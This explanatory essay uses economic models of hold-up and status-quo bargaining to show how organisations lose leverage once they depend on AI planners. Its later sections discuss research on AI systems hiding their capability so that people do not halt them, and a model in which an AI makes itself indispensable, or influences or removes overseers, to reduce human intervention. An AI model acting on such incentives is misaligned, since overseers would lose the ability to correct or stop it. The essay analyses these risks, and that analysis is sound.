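The standard laboratory test of take-it-or-leave-it offers is the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the division, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) point out in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* that people often reject offers they consider unfair. The usual norm is that the proposer should make a fair offer and the other player should reject an unfair one, even at a personal cost.

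A sense of fairness raises the minimum that a proposer has to offer, but it doesn't stop the proposer from gaining when the fall-back gets worse. Niszczota and Antoniou describe a formula in which a person who falls short of a norm suffers a loss that grows with the square of the shortfall. The same kind of formula can describe an approver who dislikes accepting less than half. Suppose that two people divide £10, and that the approver would get r if she refused. She accepts a share x below £5 when

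x − 0.1(5 − x)² ≥ r

The 0.1 is an invented measure of how much she minds unfair offers. She accepts £3.29 or more if she could get £3 by refusing, and £1.34 or more if she would get nothing. Her minimum therefore drops by £1.95, while a purely selfish approver's would drop by the full £3. Her dislike of unfair offers raises her minimum most when her fall-back is worst, but it doesn't make up for a bad fall-back, because she still ends up with less than half of what she could have insisted on before.

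Refusing out of anger may also be harder outside the laboratory. In the ultimatum game, a rejection takes money from the person who made the insulting offer. When a coordinator rejects a rota program's draft, the program loses nothing and most of the burden falls on her colleagues. She might still want to punish the supplier or the managers who chose the software, but rejecting the rota is a poor way to do that.

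### When the offer comes from an AI

Niszczota and Antoniou cite two experiments from 2025 in which AI systems acted as proposers in the ultimatum game. In one, Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded a higher minimum share when a large language model made the offer. In the other, Borthakur and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI system than from a human, and reported more negative emotions after unfair offers from an AI.

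Niszczota and Antoniou then asked whether people think such refusals are justified, in two experiments with 2,658 participants in total, drawn from representative UK and US samples. Participants rated how socially appropriate different actions were and earned a bonus if they matched the most common answer. They considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human. These ratings measure what people think others approve of, not what they would do with their own money at stake.

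If people hold machines to a higher standard, an AI planner may have to offer somewhat better terms than a human proposer would. Experiments with the standard ultimatum game can show that people are more willing to refuse an AI, but not how much more an AI proposer could obtain as people's alternatives got worse, because refusing always leaves them with nothing.

A bargaining experiment in which people did have alternatives points in a similar direction. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 Americans bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree without the third. Some players were labelled "AI", although humans made every decision. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round than those labelled "human", mostly because they got smaller shares in the deals they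 joined.

The gap was £0.223 per round where humans appeared to be in the majority, compared with £0.117 where AI players appeared to be. One explanation is that two players who appear to be human can make a deal without the AI player, while a lone human among AI players has no other human to deal with. If so, the penalty for being an AI depends partly on the other players' alternatives. Godazgar and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory and didn't test that explanation. Players could also make counter-offers, unlike a coordinator who can only approve or refuse a draft.

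## How does relying on one AI planner weaken the buyer's position?

In Oregon the law set the fall-back, and voters could do little to change it when a budget came up. A hospital that buys an AI planner usually starts with a decent fall-back, because its staff still know how to make a rota without the software, but it weakens that fall-back as it adapts to the planner. This exposes the hospital to hold-up, in which a vendor can demand better terms because the customer's investments are worth little elsewhere. *The holdup game* (2020) credits the economist Victor Goldberg with bringing the term into modern use in 1976. He noted that a firm can choose among several suppliers before it decides where to build, but that its supplier faces much less competition once the relationship has begun.

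The buyer's exposure to hold-up depends on how hard it is to stop using the planner, even if any single rota is easy to reject. A vendor whose customer can't leave may charge more or change the software to suit other customers.

### A better planner and a poorer hospital

Suppose a planner is worth £100,000 to a hospital over one contract period and the hospital's best alternative is worth £80,000, so the planner adds £20,000. If running it costs the vendor nothing and the two sides split the gain equally, the fee is £10,000 and the hospital ends up with £90,000.

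The hospital then reorganises around the planner. It connects the software to its payroll and leave records, trains coordinators to check drafts, and stops maintaining the spreadsheet. The planner is now worth 120, but the alternative is worth only 30. When the contract comes up for renewal, the two sides split the resulting gain of 90 equally, so the fee rises to 45 and the hospital keeps 75. Although the reorganisation raised the planner's value by 20, it left the hospital 15 worse off.

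If V is the value of the planner and r the value of the alternative, an equal split leaves the hospital with

r + (V − r)/2 = (V + r)/2

The hospital therefore loses as much when the alternative's value falls by a point as it gains when the planner's value rises by a point. It benefits from the reorganisation only if the planner improves by more than the alternative declines. With a planner worth 120, the alternative would have to stay above 60 for the hospital to benefit.

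A hospital that negotiates harder could do better. If it gets a share s of the gain instead of half, it has 80 + 20s before the reorganisation and 30 + 90s afterwards, so it benefits from reorganising only if s is above 5/7. If s is zero, the vendor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the setter model, and the hospital drops from 80 to 30.

A hospital that sees this coming might not reorganise at all, and so lose the extra 20. Or it might pay to protect its alternative. Suppose that for 5 it can keep the spreadsheet up to date and a clerk in practice, so the alternative stays at 80 while the planner still improves to 120. The hospital then gets 100 from the split, or 95 after paying the 5. The clerk saves the hospital far more than she costs, even though an accountant would see her as pure waste because nobody uses her rotas.

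### Why not fix the price in advance?

A long contract with a fee of 10 would leave the hospital with 110 after the reorganisation. Much of the economic literature on hold-up is about why such contracts only partly protect people.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, worked out how much one side can take from the other after an investment. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, of which $1,500 covers running costs and $4,000 the cost of the press. After that, the printer could get only $1,000 a day by moving the press elsewhere, though a second publisher nearby would pay up to $3,500 for its services. The quasi-rent, which is what the press earns beyond its running costs and its value elsewhere, is $3,000 a day. The first publisher can cut his payment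 almost to $3,500 before the printer would do better with the second, so $2,000 of the quasi-rent is at risk. Without the second publisher, all $3,000 would be at risk.

The printer can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper that misses a day loses that day's sales, so the printer could claim a breakdown and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues point out that even an illegal threat to remove the press is credible, because the newspaper would suffer heavy losses before a court could act. They suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally don't. A rota is more like a newspaper, since the hospital needs it by a fixed date.

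In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) distinguished generic assets, which are equally useful to any partner, from specific ones. Simple market contracts usually work well for generic assets. Specific assets make the buyer and the supplier depend on each other. No contract can cover every event, so an unexpected change with high stakes may tempt one of them to stop cooperating.

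In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) uses the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine to explain what happens when a contract has gaps. The contract requires pure coal, but coal can have many impurities. Ten years later, the impurity that matters is ash, which the contract doesn't mention. The mine can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and demand a high price for anything better. The plant's owner has to pay because transporting coal from another mine would cost too much. An owner who expects this may instead build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport every year.

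Hart and Sanford Grossman defined ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The parties to a contract for an AI planner can easily specify the fee and the hours of service, but it is much harder to specify how the next version of the model should weigh equal weekend shifts against the needs of a surgeon with a newborn. The vendor owns the model, so the vendor decides when to replace it and with what.

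The power plant can solve its problem by buying the mine. A hospital can't buy the vendor, but if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the hospital may be able to run the model on its own computers and decide when it changes. Hart's theory also predicts a drawback, because a mine manager who becomes an employee has less reason to think of improvements, and a hospital with its own copy would similarly lose the vendor's steady work on the product. Buying the mine also achieves little if nobody can replace its manager, because she can then demand a large raise for switching to low-ash coal.

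### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

The best-known example of hold-up is a dispute between General Motors and Fisher Body, which supplied its car bodies, though economists still disagree about whether it was hold-up. In Klein and colleagues' account, General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. This protected Fisher, which had to invest heavily to supply them. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6% and barred Fisher from charging it more than other customers. Demand then shifted rapidly from open to closed cars. General Motors came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. By 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it bought the rest of Fisher.

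Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, checked the records and rejected this account. Fisher built eight body plants between 1922 and 1925, each near a General Motors plant. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and the eldest Fisher brother sat on its executive committee from 1922. Coase thought it absurd that men in such positions would have damaged the company. He found only a disagreement about who should pay for the new plants in the testimony that Klein and colleagues relied on.

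Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepted that the plants were close together but maintained that Fisher had held up General Motors in another way. The 1919 contract did not specify where new plants should go. When General Motors asked in 1922 for plants beside its own, Fisher used its own reluctance to make General Motors pay half of the extra investment. The price formula, which was supposed to give Fisher a return on its own capital, stayed the same, so Fisher earned more on less money. General Motors had promised to buy its bodies only from Fisher, and this clause, which protected Fisher, had left General Motors exposed.

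Coase had a more innocent explanation for such payments. Businessmen had told him in 1931 and 1932 that customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to their use. The main disagreement is therefore whether General Motors got a bad deal because it had no alternative, and the location of the plants can't settle that. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) also mentions researchers who attribute the merger to better coordination of production and to shared learning, neither of which involves hold-up.

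The clearest case of hold-up in the story came after the merger. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, describes how the six Fisher brothers, who had lost a fortune in the Depression, threatened in March 1934 to leave General Motors together. They wanted an option to buy 200,000 General Motors shares at $40 each and settled for 100,000, which top executives of General Motors and its main shareholder, Du Pont, provided out of their own holdings. The executives gave in because the brothers had kept the management of the body business separate, so eight years after the merger nobody else at General Motors understood it well enough to run it. General Motors was vulnerable even though it owned every plant, as Hart's example of the irreplaceable mine manager would suggest. A hospital that owned its planner could be in the same position if only two people knew how it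 worked.

Coase thought that contracts usually dealt with the risk of making specific investments. His example was A. O. Smith, which used highly specialised equipment to make car frames for General Motors, and the two companies got on well for decades. Klein replies that contracts and reputation usually prevent hold-ups but sometimes fail. He also cites research showing that firms are more likely to merge when they have made larger investments specific to each other. This suggests that firms take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how often hold-ups happen.

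### What the hospital can't take with it

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, examined the networks of firms that supply AI systems. They note that model providers can lock in the firms that build on their models by bundling the models with developer tools and other features. An application that relies on one model's quirks may be costly to "transplant" to another. They do not estimate the cost of moving.

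For a hospital there are two different costs, because it could move to another vendor or give up AI planners altogether.

| What the hospital has invested in | If it moves to another vendor | If it gives up AI planners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts (written instructions to the model) and links to other software | Staff rewrite and test them again | Worth almost nothing |
| The planner's stored memory of past rotas and corrections | Lost, unless the hospital can export it in a usable form | Useful only as a record |
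| Staff trained to check drafts | Mostly still useful | Little help in making a rota from scratch |
| The spreadsheet and the skills it abandoned | No loss, since the new planner doesn't need them | Staff have to rebuild them |

An investment is specific to a vendor, in Williamson's sense, only if it loses value when the buyer switches to another vendor. Abandoning its spreadsheet makes the hospital dependent on AI planners in general, so it could have five vendors to choose from and still be unable to refuse a feature that all five planners share.

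Stored memory also gives the vendor an advantage in negotiation. Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that power shifts towards whichever side can better record and recall their shared history. In one scenario, a customer disputes a decision and the company cites archived conversations of which the customer has no copy. The argument is theoretical and mainly concerns consumers, but it applies to a hospital too. A vendor that has logged every draft a coordinator rejected over three years has a good idea of the worst rota she will accept. The setter model assumes that the proposer knows this. That was a strong assumption when the proposer was a school board, but it may be realistic for an AI planner that keeps such records.

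### Who gains from the dependence?

The vendor is the most likely to gain because it sets the fee, but others may gain too. Hospitals often hire an integrator, a firm that connects the model to their own systems. If only the integrator understands those connections, it has the same kind of power as the Fisher brothers. Suppose the vendor, the integrator and the hospital must all agree before the planner can run, and they split the gain of 90 equally. The hospital then gets 30 + 30 = 60, compared with 75 when it dealt only with the vendor. If several firms could do the integrator's job, it could charge little more than the going rate.

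Dependence can affect what the model drafts, even though the model can't raise a fee. A hospital that can't leave has to tolerate a larger preference gap than one that can, whoever collects the money. If the planner also favours AI options, as the models in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* did, the vendor would benefit from the extra reliance even if it hadn't sought it. Running the model on the hospital's own computers would remove the vendor's power over the fee, but the preference gap would remain unless someone at the hospital knew how to correct it.

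Hold-up doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Klein argues that it needs only a change that the contract doesn't cover and a reputation too weak to stop one side from taking advantage. He considers Williamson's definition of opportunism, which includes lying and subtler forms of deceit, misleading. For example, a vendor can raise its fee at renewal by as much as the customer will accept without breaking any promise.

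### Can't the hospital change vendors?

Many companies sell AI systems, so a customer who dislikes one can threaten to switch to another. Suppose a rival's planner would be worth 100 to the reorganised hospital after paying the rival's fee, and that moving costs 25. The hospital's alternative is then worth 75 instead of 30, and it gets 97.5 from its existing vendor, compared with 90 before it reorganised. Competition keeps the hospital's share above 90 as long as moving costs less than 40. If moving costs more than 70, the neglected spreadsheet is the better alternative and the rival makes no difference.

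Klein and colleagues stress that a supplier gains power over a customer who has adapted to it, even if the market was completely open before the deal. Competition before the deal can still help the hospital get a discount at the start. The vendor gains 35 from the reorganisation and the hospital loses 15, so a discount of between 15 and 35 would leave both better off. If several vendors compete hard for the contract, the winner might even offer a discount equal to the full 45 it expects to charge later.

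Such a discount compensates the hospital only if it foresees how dependent it will become and bargains accordingly. The money may also go to the finance department, while the ward coordinator has to work with the rotas. *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) gives an example of competition failing to protect customers, in which a government hires a private company to run a water system for 30 years. The company has little reason to maintain the pipes towards the end if it doubts that the government will renew the contract, and it can let the quality of service decline if it is confident of renewal.

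A hospital loses less by switching planners if it can export its prompts and its planner's memory in a form that a rival can read, and better AI systems may soon do much of the work of rewriting the connections. Dorri and Zwick propose that enforceable rights to take one's data elsewhere would reduce the harm from one-sided memory, though they haven't tested this. Portability doesn't help with the lost skills. The hospital may also have less choice than it appears to, because, according to Hopkins and colleagues, a handful of organisations dominate the creation of the most advanced models. Two rota programs from different firms could run on the same model and share its preference gap.

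Falling prices help a customer who can switch vendors. If a rival cuts its fee by 10, the hospital's alternative improves by 10, so with an equal split the hospital gets 5 more from its existing vendor. Price cuts don't help a hospital for which switching is prohibitively expensive, at least until the rival becomes cheap enough to beat the spreadsheet. Lower prices also encourage more organisations to reorganise around AI planners.

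### When the vendor needs the hospital too

Dorri and Zwick draw on the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory that one party's power over another comes from the other's dependence. People depend more on a partner the more they want what it controls, and less the more easily they can get it elsewhere. A hospital that needs a rota every month and has no other way to make one therefore depends heavily on its vendor. A vendor can depend just as much on its customers, but one with 500 other customers can replace the hospital's fees fairly easily.

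In the example, the vendor had nothing to gain by dropping the hospital. Suppose instead that its engineers could earn 20 working for somebody else. The gain from continuing is then 120 − 30 − 20 = 70, and the hospital gets 65 instead of 75. A vendor that has built a special product for one very large customer is in the opposite position, like the printer with a press in the wrong place. Hopkins and colleagues note that large enterprise customers can have considerable influence over model providers, though a single hospital probably has little unless it negotiates jointly with others.

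A vendor might also avoid exploiting a customer for fear of losing other business. Klein and colleagues explain that this fear deters a firm when the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain. Suppose that raising the hospital's fee from 10 to 45 gains the vendor 35 once, and that the bad publicity costs it 10 a year. At 10% interest, losing 10 a year forever is equivalent to losing 100 now, so the vendor would not raise the fee. If it expects to withdraw the product in three years, the loss is worth only about 25, so it would raise the fee.

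Reputation also protects buyers only if other customers find out how a vendor has behaved. They will notice a fee that quadruples, but a gradual decline in quality is harder to prove. A vendor could move the hospital to a cheaper model and call the change an upgrade, just as the printer could blame a breakdown. The hospital would need someone who could still make a good rota by hand to show that the new ones were worse.

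## How can each approval make the next refusal more costly?

The coordinator approves a new rota every month, and each approval can change what would happen if she refused the next one. Romer and Rosenthal left this out of their 1978 setter model, where the law fixes the fall-back. Later researchers studied an "endogenous status quo", a fall-back that depends on earlier decisions.

An approved rota may become the fall-back if it stays in force until the coordinator signs another. Approval can also make a separate fall-back less usable, as with the neglected spreadsheet.

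### When the last approved plan stays in force

Many laws continue until somebody changes them. Baron (1996), in *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, modelled a legislature in which the last programme enacted stays in place each session unless a new one passes. When the legislators choose a single quantity, such as the size of the programme, the outcome tends towards what the median legislator wants.

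A single approver choosing a single quantity is also fairly safe. Suppose the coordinator wants four doctors on call, has a fall-back of three, and approves a draft with five. If five stays in force until she signs something else, she will refuse any later draft with more, so she remains one doctor away from her ideal, as she was at the start.

A lasting fall-back can even help both sides. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending*, compared programmes like Medicare, which continue until Congress changes them, with spending that the parties must renegotiate each period. A party that loses power can refuse cuts to a programme that continues by default. In their model, such programmes lead to more spending on public goods. They also make both parties better off in expectation, before either knows who will hold power, if the parties are patient, power changes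 hands often and their preferences are not too far apart.

The rule works less well when needs change. Suppose the coordinator wants six doctors on call during the three months of winter and four for the rest of the year. Four are on call now, and the software always drafts as many as it can. If she approves six for winter, she will have six all year, because the software will never draft fewer. So she refuses, and spends the winter two doctors short. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, found more generally that when preferences change and each agreement becomes the next fall-back, the two sides disagree more often than they would with a fixed fall-back, and negotiations can stop completely. An expiry date would solve the coordinator's problem, since she could approve six doctors until March. Bowen, Chen and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Flexible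 Budgetary Institutions*, similarly found that sunset provisions can restore efficiency in public budgets.

An old plan can also become a worse fallback even when the coordinator's preferences stay the same. Last spring's rota, for example, doesn't include the surgeon who joined in June. Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, show that whoever controls the agenda can exploit this deterioration. Their *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (2025) traces the proposer's leverage to the need for "something to be done".

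### How a committee can approve its way to a worse plan

A committee that decides by majority vote can end up worse off than it started, even if its members look ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that would fit a hospital. Three department heads vote on four staffing plans. The planner ranks them W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and plan Z is in force.

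| Department head | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| A | Z, W, X, Y |
| B | X, Y, Z, W |
| C | Y, Z, W, X |

Voting has three rounds, and the plan that wins one round is the fall-back in the next. In each round the planner drafts its favourite among the plans that a majority prefers to the fall-back. Z is the first fall-back, so the planner drafts Y, which B and C prefer. Once Y wins, it drafts X, and once X wins, it drafts W.

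In round one the planner drafts Y. If the heads approve it, they move to X and then to W in the remaining two rounds. If they refuse, they stay at Z, then move to Y and then to X. The vote on Y is therefore a choice between W and X. A and C prefer W, so they approve. The committee finishes with W, which all three heads rank below Z, the plan they started with.

The heads can foresee all this and still fail to prevent it. They could keep Z by refusing every draft, but B and C would vote for Y in the last round because they prefer it to Z, so no head trusts the others to keep refusing.

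Ali and colleagues prove that a setter with enough rounds gets her favourite plan from any starting point if, for every other plan, she and a majority both prefer some alternative. This condition usually holds when plans differ in three or more respects, as rotas do, and usually fails when they differ in only one or two. The result also requires a last round. In earlier models where voters could reconsider indefinitely, the setter had much less power.

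A person with a veto can't fall into this trap, because she can keep the starting plan by refusing every change. A hospital worried about its planner might therefore be safer with one coordinator who can block a rota than with a committee that votes on it.

The value of a veto over time also depends on whether its holder can propose. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied three players who repeatedly divide a fixed sum, keeping the previous division if a proposal fails. A proposal needs the votes of the one player with a veto and at least one other player. If the veto player can also propose, he gradually acquires nearly everything. The player whose vote he needs asks for a premium each time, because giving him a larger share now weakens her position later. More patient players ask for a larger premium, which slows the process but doesn't stop it. Laboratory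 groups behaved much as the model predicts.

If the veto player can never propose, he can't improve on his starting share. The hospital coordinator is in this position.

### When approval wears out the alternative

The coordinator's veto protects her less when her starting point gets worse. Suppose the spreadsheet puts three doctors on call, and one round of using the software reduces that number to two. She still wants four and loses a point for each doctor above or below four. In each of two rounds, the software drafts the largest rota she will approve.

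| What the coordinator does | Doctors in round one | Doctors in round two | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses the first draft | 3 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Approves without looking ahead | 5 | 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Approves only what is worth the later cost | 4 | 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

A short-sighted coordinator compares the draft's five doctors with her fall-back of three, finds them equally bad, and approves the draft. In round two her fall-back is only two, so she approves a draft with six. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but she loses one point more overall than if she had refused the first draft.

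A coordinator who looks ahead knows that if she approves anything in round one, she will lose one extra point in round two. Refusing loses her a point now, so she approves the first draft only if she loses nothing now by approving it, which requires exactly four doctors. The software then drafts four, because this leads to ten doctors over the two rounds, while a refusal would lead to eight.

The formula for the first round is

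|x − 4| ≤ |r − 4| − k

where x is the draft, r is today's fall-back and k is the later cost of approving. If she cares only half as much about round two as about round one, k falls to a half and she will approve up to 4.5 doctors. The extra concession works like the premium in Nunnari's model. It compensates her for a weaker position later, but she still has that weaker position when round two arrives, and still gets six doctors.

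Looking ahead is harder in practice than in the example, because the coordinator would have to know that her signature affects the spreadsheet and by how much. A spreadsheet looks the same after a month without use, so nobody discovers that it no longer works until somebody needs it.

### When many people approve

Now suppose the hospital has 20 ward coordinators who share one spreadsheet and one clerk who understands it. If they all use the software, the fall-back still drops from three doctors to two, but each approval accounts for only a twentieth of that drop. Each approval therefore later takes 0.05 points from the coordinator who gave it and 0.05 points from each of the other 19, so the total loss is still one point.

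She looks ahead and approves anything up to 4.95 doctors, as does everyone else. The clerk has nothing to do, the fall-back drops to two, and all the coordinators approve six doctors in round two. Each loses 2.95 points, compared with two points if they had all refused the first draft. With 100 coordinators, each would approve up to 4.99 doctors.

Refusing alone wouldn't help any coordinator much, because if the other 19 approve, the fall-back drops to 2.05 whatever the last one does. They would have to act together, by agreeing to insist on better drafts or by paying jointly to keep the clerk in practice. No coordinator could justify that expense from their own budget alone. A coordinator who expects to change jobs before round two won't be affected by the lower fall-back, and will approve as if there were no round two.

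### Can people end up worse off than before AI?

The hospital that reorganised around its planner ended up with a result worth 75, though it could once have had 80 without a planner. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that the same could happen to people in general. He questions the hope that people and AI systems will keep needing each other and that the relationship will therefore stay good for both. Bargaining guarantees people only their fall-back, which can be worse than life before AI.

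In his model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources, of which people get a share x. Their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are in their hands. Before AI, people had the whole unit and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises s. If s rises to 4, people get the same 0.63 from a quarter of the resources.

The AI's output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as people's share, x, is large enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If their share is smaller, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of this, where θ ranges from 0 if the AI depends on people completely to 1 if it doesn't need them. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff, and its alignment, α, is the weight on the human payoff. If α is zero, the AI gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. If bargaining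 fails, people lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI.

Consider an AI with no concern for people. Alone, it would produce κθ, so it gains from a deal only if κ(1 − x) is greater than κθ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ. People gain, compared with life before AI, only if x is greater than x_h, the share that gives them their old payoff. Mohseni's condition combines the two. A division that leaves both better off than they would be without each other exists only if

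θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where x̄ is the minimum share. Capability cancels out, so what matters is how independent the AI is. If x_h is 0.25 and x̄ is 0.1, the limit is 0.75. Once AI systems can produce three quarters as much without people as with them, no such division exists.

People can lose out well before that point if the AI has most of the bargaining power. They then get either their fall-back or the payoff from the minimum share, whichever is larger. With s at 4 and δ at one half, the fall-back is worth 0.32 and the payoff from the minimum share is 0.33. People would accept about half of what they had before AI, because refusing would leave them with slightly less.

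When the AI is fully independent, only alignment can keep people above their old payoff. Mohseni shows that α must then be at least κx_h/(κx_h + 0.63). With x_h still at 0.25, the minimum is 0.80 if κ is 10 and 0.975 if κ is 100. The units are arbitrary, but the increase suggests that without a good fall-back, even a small preference gap can leave people worse off than before.

Much depends on assumptions that Mohseni states but doesn't derive. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, and that people lose more when bargaining fails. But AI may not become more independent if new kinds of human work keep appearing. His result about near-perfect alignment also assumes that the AI's goals can always use more resources. If human productivity grew as fast as AI capability, the alignment required could stay well below 1. And if AI systems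 could get what they wanted without taking anything from people, δ would be zero and people would keep their old standard of living. Mohseni accepts these points. His claim that people could fall below where they started depends on AI systems competing with them for things like land, energy and materials.

### Why a promise of restraint may not help

The proposer could promise not to exploit a worse fall-back. Suppose one round of using the software reduces the coordinator's fall-back from three doctors to one. Without that promise, if she approves the first draft, she will have to accept seven doctors in round two and lose three points. If she refuses it, she loses only two points in total, so she refuses even a draft with exactly four doctors.

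Both sides would do better if the software drafted four doctors now and five later. She would lose only one point, and the software would get nine doctors over the two rounds instead of eight. The supplier might promise this, but by round two she would approve seven, so the software would have no reason to draft only five. She refuses because she foresees this.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem and have used it to explain wars. Mohseni draws on James Fearon and Robert Powell, who argued that a party whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The declining party may therefore prefer to act while it still can.

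Mohseni applies the argument to AI in a two-period model. After the first period, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI and keep their current terms, which they do if they expect the next agreement to give them less. Halting can leave both sides worse off than an agreement they could have reached, and a binding promise about the second period would prevent this loss. But the promise would have to bind a party that might later outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni concludes that people should obtain binding promises early, because the terms will reflect who is stronger at the time.

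People also need to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI that proved highly capable, in his model such an AI gains by hiding its capability, provided that hiding has little downside and is hard to detect. This holds even for a well-aligned AI that values continuing.

### Does a planner gain by becoming indispensable?

In the account so far, the fall-back worsens as a side effect of using the planner. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a capable AI system could gain from making itself indispensable, even if its goal is harmless. For this to hold, the system only has to behave as if it were pursuing an objective.

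Let X* be what the system would achieve if nobody intervened. Suppose people stop or redirect it with probability v, and each intervention lowers the result by L on average. The expected result is then X* − vL, so anything that makes people less likely to intervene raises it, if nothing else changes.

The argument applies only if the goal takes time, the system must keep operating until it achieves the goal, and the system treats the goal as settled and sees no value in correction. A system that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, or to know better what it should be doing, could gain from their power to intervene. Clark says researchers dispute how common systems with settled goals are, so he has identified an incentive but has not shown that existing systems act on it.

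Clark considers several responses to the threat of intervention, including compliance, influence over the overseers and removal of the overseers. To become indispensable, the system makes itself essential to outcomes that people value. Compared with simply complying, the gain is

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the chance of success, Δ is the part of d that success recovers, and c is the cost of the effort. With probability p, people notice and intervene, which causes a loss of d′.

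Suppose L is 50 and v is 0.2, so d is 10. Becoming indispensable would halve v, which recovers 5. If q is 0.8, c is 1, p is 0.05 and d′ is 60, the gain is 4 − 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the attempt is worthwhile. If it succeeds, v falls to 0.1 and d to 5. Halving v again would recover only 2.5, and the gain would be 2 − 1 − 2.75 = −1.75. The system therefore makes no second attempt, and people still intervene a tenth of the time.

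This is why Clark says that the incentive limits itself. Each success leaves less to recover, while the cost of another attempt stays the same. He adds that his model covers one round at a time. He conjectures, but hasn't proved, that repeated attempts would settle at a point where people still have some real control.

The limit looks weak for a commercial planner. Clark counts the cost of becoming indispensable as capability diverted to being useful, but a rota program's supplier already sells usefulness, and customers don't punish software for being helpful. If c and p are both close to zero, the gain is qΔ, which is positive however rarely people intervene. The remaining limit is the chance that the attempt to become indispensable fails. Clark's example of such a failure is people building substitutes, as a hospital does when it keeps its spreadsheet in working order.

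An approver who rarely refuses may still be in control. Clark calls it trust when people who are well informed and fully able to intervene choose not to, and capture when the system has degraded their information or their options. If the coordinator can no longer judge a rota, her approval isn't informed, even if nobody meant to deceive her.

### Gradual disempowerment

The same loss of control could occur across a whole society without any system seeking it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and called the process gradual disempowerment. As Mohseni summarises it, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation removes that reason. Clark describes people keeping their formal authority but losing effective influence through ordinary competition, without any single harmful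 act.

The example of the 20 coordinators shows how this could happen on a small scale. Each approves a draft that is better for her than refusing, and together they lose the alternative that made refusal possible. Mohseni cites research showing that governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them, which gives the argument some support by analogy. But those governments still consist of people, and the comparison can't show how quickly AI would have a similar effect.

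Mohseni adds that people have leverage only if the AI can't get the same thing from someone else. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they compete until each gets no more than it would get without a deal. A group that controls something scarce, such as computer chips, could stay well off for much longer than others. Gradual disempowerment might therefore affect most people while a few still prosper.

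Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a higher bar for calling such a loss permanent, requiring that people have no realistic way to regain control. They agree that extensive delegation could gradually reduce people's control, but argue that delegation alone doesn't show that the loss is permanent. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

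The two positions are compatible. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could become irreversible, while Sienicki and Sienicki ask for evidence that it has become so in a particular case. For a hospital, that evidence would include whether it can still replace its AI planner and whether anyone there can still make a rota without it.

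## How hard is it already to do without an AI system?

The US Defense Department took about seven months in 2026 to stop using one AI model, although it had chosen to leave and could turn to several other vendors. In other cases, a vendor or a government decided when customers would lose access. An organisation that loses its AI system can cope if its staff can still do the work themselves, but a few studies suggest that people do some tasks worse without AI after relying on it.

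### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024. Analysts often reached it through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software firm Palantir that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. In February 2026 Claude was still the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*.

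The dispute was over what the military could use Claude for, not over a plan Claude had drafted, so the case shows how hard it is to leave a vendor but not how people respond to individual drafts. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent that acts by itself, and that Claude had no connection to weapons.

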